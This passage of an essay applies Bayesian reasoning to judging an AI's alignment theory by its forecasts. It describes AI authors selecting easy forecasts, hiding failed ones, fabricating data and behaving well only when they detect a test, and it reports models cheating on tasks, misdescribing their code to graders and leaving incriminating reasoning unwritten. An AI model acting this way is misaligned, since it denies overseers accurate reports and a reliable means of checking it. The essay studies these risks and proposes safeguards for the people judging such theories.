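Ten successes all but rule out Guess. But no number of further successes can raise the probability of General above 0.25, because each success has a probability of 0.9 under both General and Local, so Local stays three times as probable as General. This limit depends only on the priors. If General had started at 0.02 and Local at 0.38, the limit would have been 0.05.

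The record of successful forecasts still raises the chance that the next forecast of the same kind comes true from 0.66 to 0.90. That is good enough for predicting how a familiar kind of chatbot will respond to a familiar kind of training, but it helps much less in deciding whether to train a far more capable system according to the theory.

### Forecasts on which the rivals disagree

Now suppose the AI makes one forecast about a more capable system, and the forecast has a 0.9 chance of coming true under General, 0.3 under Local and 0.5 under Guess. If it comes true, the probability of General rises from 0.25 to about 0.5. A million more forecasts of the earlier kind could not have raised it that far. If the forecast fails, the probability of General falls to about 0.05.

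The earlier forecasts still mattered. If the AI had made only the forecast about the more capable system, its success would have raised the probability of General from 0.1 to just 0.19, because a lucky guess would still have been the most likely explanation.

A forecast can also be informative because what it forecasts rarely happens, which is to say that its *base rate* is low. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts an unusual failure in a familiar kind of model, and a guesser would have had only a 0.1 chance of being right. This counts against Guess about as much as four of the original forecasts do. But if Local and General imply the failure equally strongly, Local remains three times as probable as General. The judge therefore has to consider how probable each hypothesis made the failure, as well as how rare such failures are.

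The 0.3 is the least well supported number in the example, because someone who suspects that the theory is only local may not have said where it will break down. Once the forecast succeeds, she can say that she always expected the pattern to reach that far. If the forecast had a 0.6 chance under Local, its success would have raised the probability of General only to 0.33. So doubters also need to say in advance where they expect the theory to fail.

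### Forecasting that nothing will go wrong

Many forecasts about alignment have the form "this training won't make that failure more common" and are often easy to get right. The base rate in the test by Chen and colleagues was 22%, so always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time. If all ten of the AI's forecasts had been of this kind, their success would have left Guess at 0.26 and General at only 0.18.

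A correct "no" forecast multiplies the odds of General against Guess by 0.9/0.78, or about 1.15. If the theory's "yes" forecasts are equally accurate, a correct "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.22, or about 4.1, which is as much as about ten correct "no" forecasts. A judge should therefore look at the score on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. When Chen and colleagues scored leading models this way, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, both close to chance.

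A forecast of no failure is much more impressive where failures have been common. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0%. Anyone who had forecast Astra's result from a theory of how its training works would have taken a real risk of being wrong.

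Even so, a score of 0% doesn't mean that the failure never happens. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 independent trials without misbehaving. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### An author with an interest in the result

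Maher's argument that predictive success is evidence of a reliable method depends on several assumptions that an AI author can violate in at least three ways.

First, the AI may choose its own forecasts. Maher's predictor gains an advantage because a random method will sometimes get the evidence wrong. Suppose, however, that the AI picks only questions it could answer correctly 90% of the time from general knowledge, without the theory. Each forecast then has a 0.9 chance of being right under Guess too, so ten successes leave the three probabilities unchanged at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

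An author who chooses the forecasts can also avoid the ones that would distinguish General from Local, but a judge can learn from the omission. Suppose an author with a general theory would offer a forecast about more capable systems 80% of the time, and an author with a local theory would do so 40% of the time. If the AI was free to offer such a forecast and didn't, the probability of General drops from 0.25 to about 0.1.

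Second, the AI may already know the results. Its "predictions" would then be accommodations, which are certain to succeed under all three hypotheses, so their success again wouldn't change the hypotheses' probabilities. Even without a leak from training data, an AI that can run experiments may try a small version of each one before it registers a forecast. That is a sensible way to make forecasts, but the judge has to know about it.

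Third, the AI may want people to accept its theory. Maher held that a bold scientist's confidence is not a sign of unreliability, but an AI trying to persuade people might sound confident regardless of what it believed.

A worse problem is that, in Maher's proof, a reliable method is reliable about everything it produces. An AI with aims of its own could be accurate where people can check and misleading where they can't. Its tested forecasts would then succeed as often as under General, even though its theory was false where it mattered most. Maher later allowed for degrees of reliability, but that doesn't solve the problem if the AI's reliability varies with the kind of question.

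*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence that language models' own values influence their answers without the answers showing it. In one experiment, adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias. This does not show that a model would plot to promote a theory, but it suggests that an AI may show less bias in a test of its impartiality than in its ordinary work if it recognizes the test.

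Reading the AI's reasoning may not reveal such a preference either. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

### When the AI runs its own tests

Dellsén argued that scientists who have made a prediction have a motive to distort the data to fit it. One of his examples is the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, who reported results from semiconductor experiments that never took place. Others caught him because he had used identical noise in different data sets. An AI that fabricated data could easily generate new noise for each data set.

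Suppose the AI tests its own forecast about a more capable system, and if the forecast fails, there is a 20% chance that the AI reports a success anyway, through dishonesty or wishful analysis. The probability of a reported success is then 0.92 under General (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 0.44 under Local (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). A reported success raises the probability of General to 0.41, compared with 0.5 if the judge could be sure the report was accurate.

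False reports most weaken the evidence from forecasts that would otherwise be the most informative. An ordinary forecast seldom fails under either General or Local, so the AI has few failures to hide. But a forecast about a more capable system usually fails under Local, so an AI with a local theory has many more failures to hide.

A misleading report can be hard to notice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes testing Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 on tasks that gave it a chance to cheat. The automatic graders marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's own descriptions made it look as if the graders were wrong. On closer inspection, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered. Someone who scored the work from the descriptions would have missed this.

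The danger is smaller when other researchers can easily check the data. Dellsén thinks easy checks have become rarer in science, but some AI experiments may be an exception. Another laboratory can repeat the whole experiment if the model's weights and training data are public, although for many leading models only the developer can do so.

He argues in favor of accommodated data that the scientist had no theory to protect while collecting them. This argument also doesn't carry over well to a fast AI researcher. If an AI runs an experiment, revises its theory and starts the next experiment within the hour, it already has a theory to protect when it collects data from the second experiment onward.

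### When models recognize tests

A theory may also be local because it holds only in tests. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Suppose that, according to a theory, some kind of training makes models honest, but models trained that way are honest only when they detect a test. The theory's forecasts will then succeed in every test the models detect and fail in real use.

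Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Models may not consider the question unless asked, but they may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

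It is less clear how much this changes their behaviour. peralice had earlier found that making a test obvious often didn't stop models from cheating. In one task, a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.1's rate of cheating only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 a few days later, and the same sentence reduced its rate from 34% to 7%. Someone who had forecast, model after model, that such a sentence would make little difference could have built up a good record and then failed completely on the next model. (The comparison covers one sentence and one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.)

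A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave better in it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

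The model's idea of what the test was for seemed to matter most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task. A theory based on these test results would have been too pessimistic about real use. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately.

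Other results point to smaller effects. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

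Developers don't always publish the figure needed to judge a forecast. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge model decided that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

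A judge needs forecasts about real use because the effect can vary in size and direction, so she can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from test results. For example, a forecast of how often a model will ignore warnings in next month's Codex records would separate a theory that is true in general from one that is true only in tests.

### Success with stronger and stronger systems

The best reason to trust an alignment theory more would be a series of successful forecasts about increasingly capable systems. A pattern that holds only for a limited range of systems could fail with each new generation of models.

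But we shouldn't expect every success to triple the odds on General, as the forecast about a more capable system did. Under Local, the pattern might fail for the next generation of models or only for a much later one. Suppose it fails at one of the next five generations, each equally likely, and the theory's forecasts have a 0.9 chance of success before that generation and a 0.3 chance from that generation on. We can start after the ten ordinary successes and ignore the small remaining chance of Guess.

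| Generations in a row on which a forecast succeeded | Probability of General |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.77 |

The first success adds little because it was also likely under most versions of Local. But someone who cares only about the next generation can be more confident. Even before the first of these forecasts, the pattern has an 85% chance of holding for the next generation, but only a 25% chance of holding for all of them.

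Some evidence suggests that forecasts can carry over to stronger models. The formula that Chen and colleagues fitted to weaker models had about the same AUC on stronger ones as when they split the models at random, so the step up in capability seems to have reduced its performance very little. They chose a simple formula because more flexible ones fitted the weaker models too closely and did worse on stronger ones. This is encouraging, but the step was modest, and they tested a fitted formula rather than a theory.

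A series of successful forecasts can also mislead if the tests stay the same. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. A theory that predicts good behavior could then keep succeeding partly because each generation recognizes the tests more easily.

The best reason to hold back is that nobody has yet checked a forecast about a system that is better than people at nearly everything, including judging an AI's work. Suppose a third of Local's probability, or 0.25, is for the pattern breaking down only in such systems. Successes on weaker systems can't distinguish this possibility from General, so, as with the earlier ceiling, General can't rise above 0.5 however many generations pass.

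The theory in the example could easily fail at that point. It concerns answers that testers can't check, and a system far more capable than its testers would presumably give many more such answers. Researchers could imitate the situation now by having much weaker testers check a strong model, and forecasts about such experiments would be worth more than another ten about familiar ones. But the imitation might leave out whatever makes the real case dangerous. Waiting for the missing evidence may also be unsafe, because the first failed forecast about a far more capable system could be the disaster that the theory was supposed to prevent.

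### What a judge should require

The AI should have as little control over the record as possible. It has to register its theory and its forecasts, with probabilities, before anyone runs the experiments, and disclose any trial runs of its own. A dated copy that the AI can't change would be enough.

People who doubt the theory should choose most of the questions, since they have the strongest motive to find cases where it would fail. They should also register their own probabilities. The 0.3 in the example would then be a probability that a real opponent had committed to and couldn't revise after a success. Some questions should concern new and more capable models, and some should concern real use. The set shouldn't consist mostly of cases where nothing is likely to go wrong.

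Someone with no stake in the theory should run the experiments and score the results by rules fixed in advance. If an AI does the scoring, it shouldn't be a copy of the AI that wrote the theory, and people should check a sample of its decisions against the original data.

Finally, the judge has to see every attempt, including discarded theories and forecasts that the AI dropped. Suppose that after the ten ordinary successes she learns of four successful forecasts about more capable systems, each with the same probabilities as before and independent of the others. The probability of General rises to 0.96. If she then learns that the AI left out two more such forecasts that failed, it falls to about 0.35. An AI should be able to withdraw a forecast if, say, the laboratory cancels the experiment, but the judge should count a forecast as a failure if the AI withdraws it after results start to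 come in.
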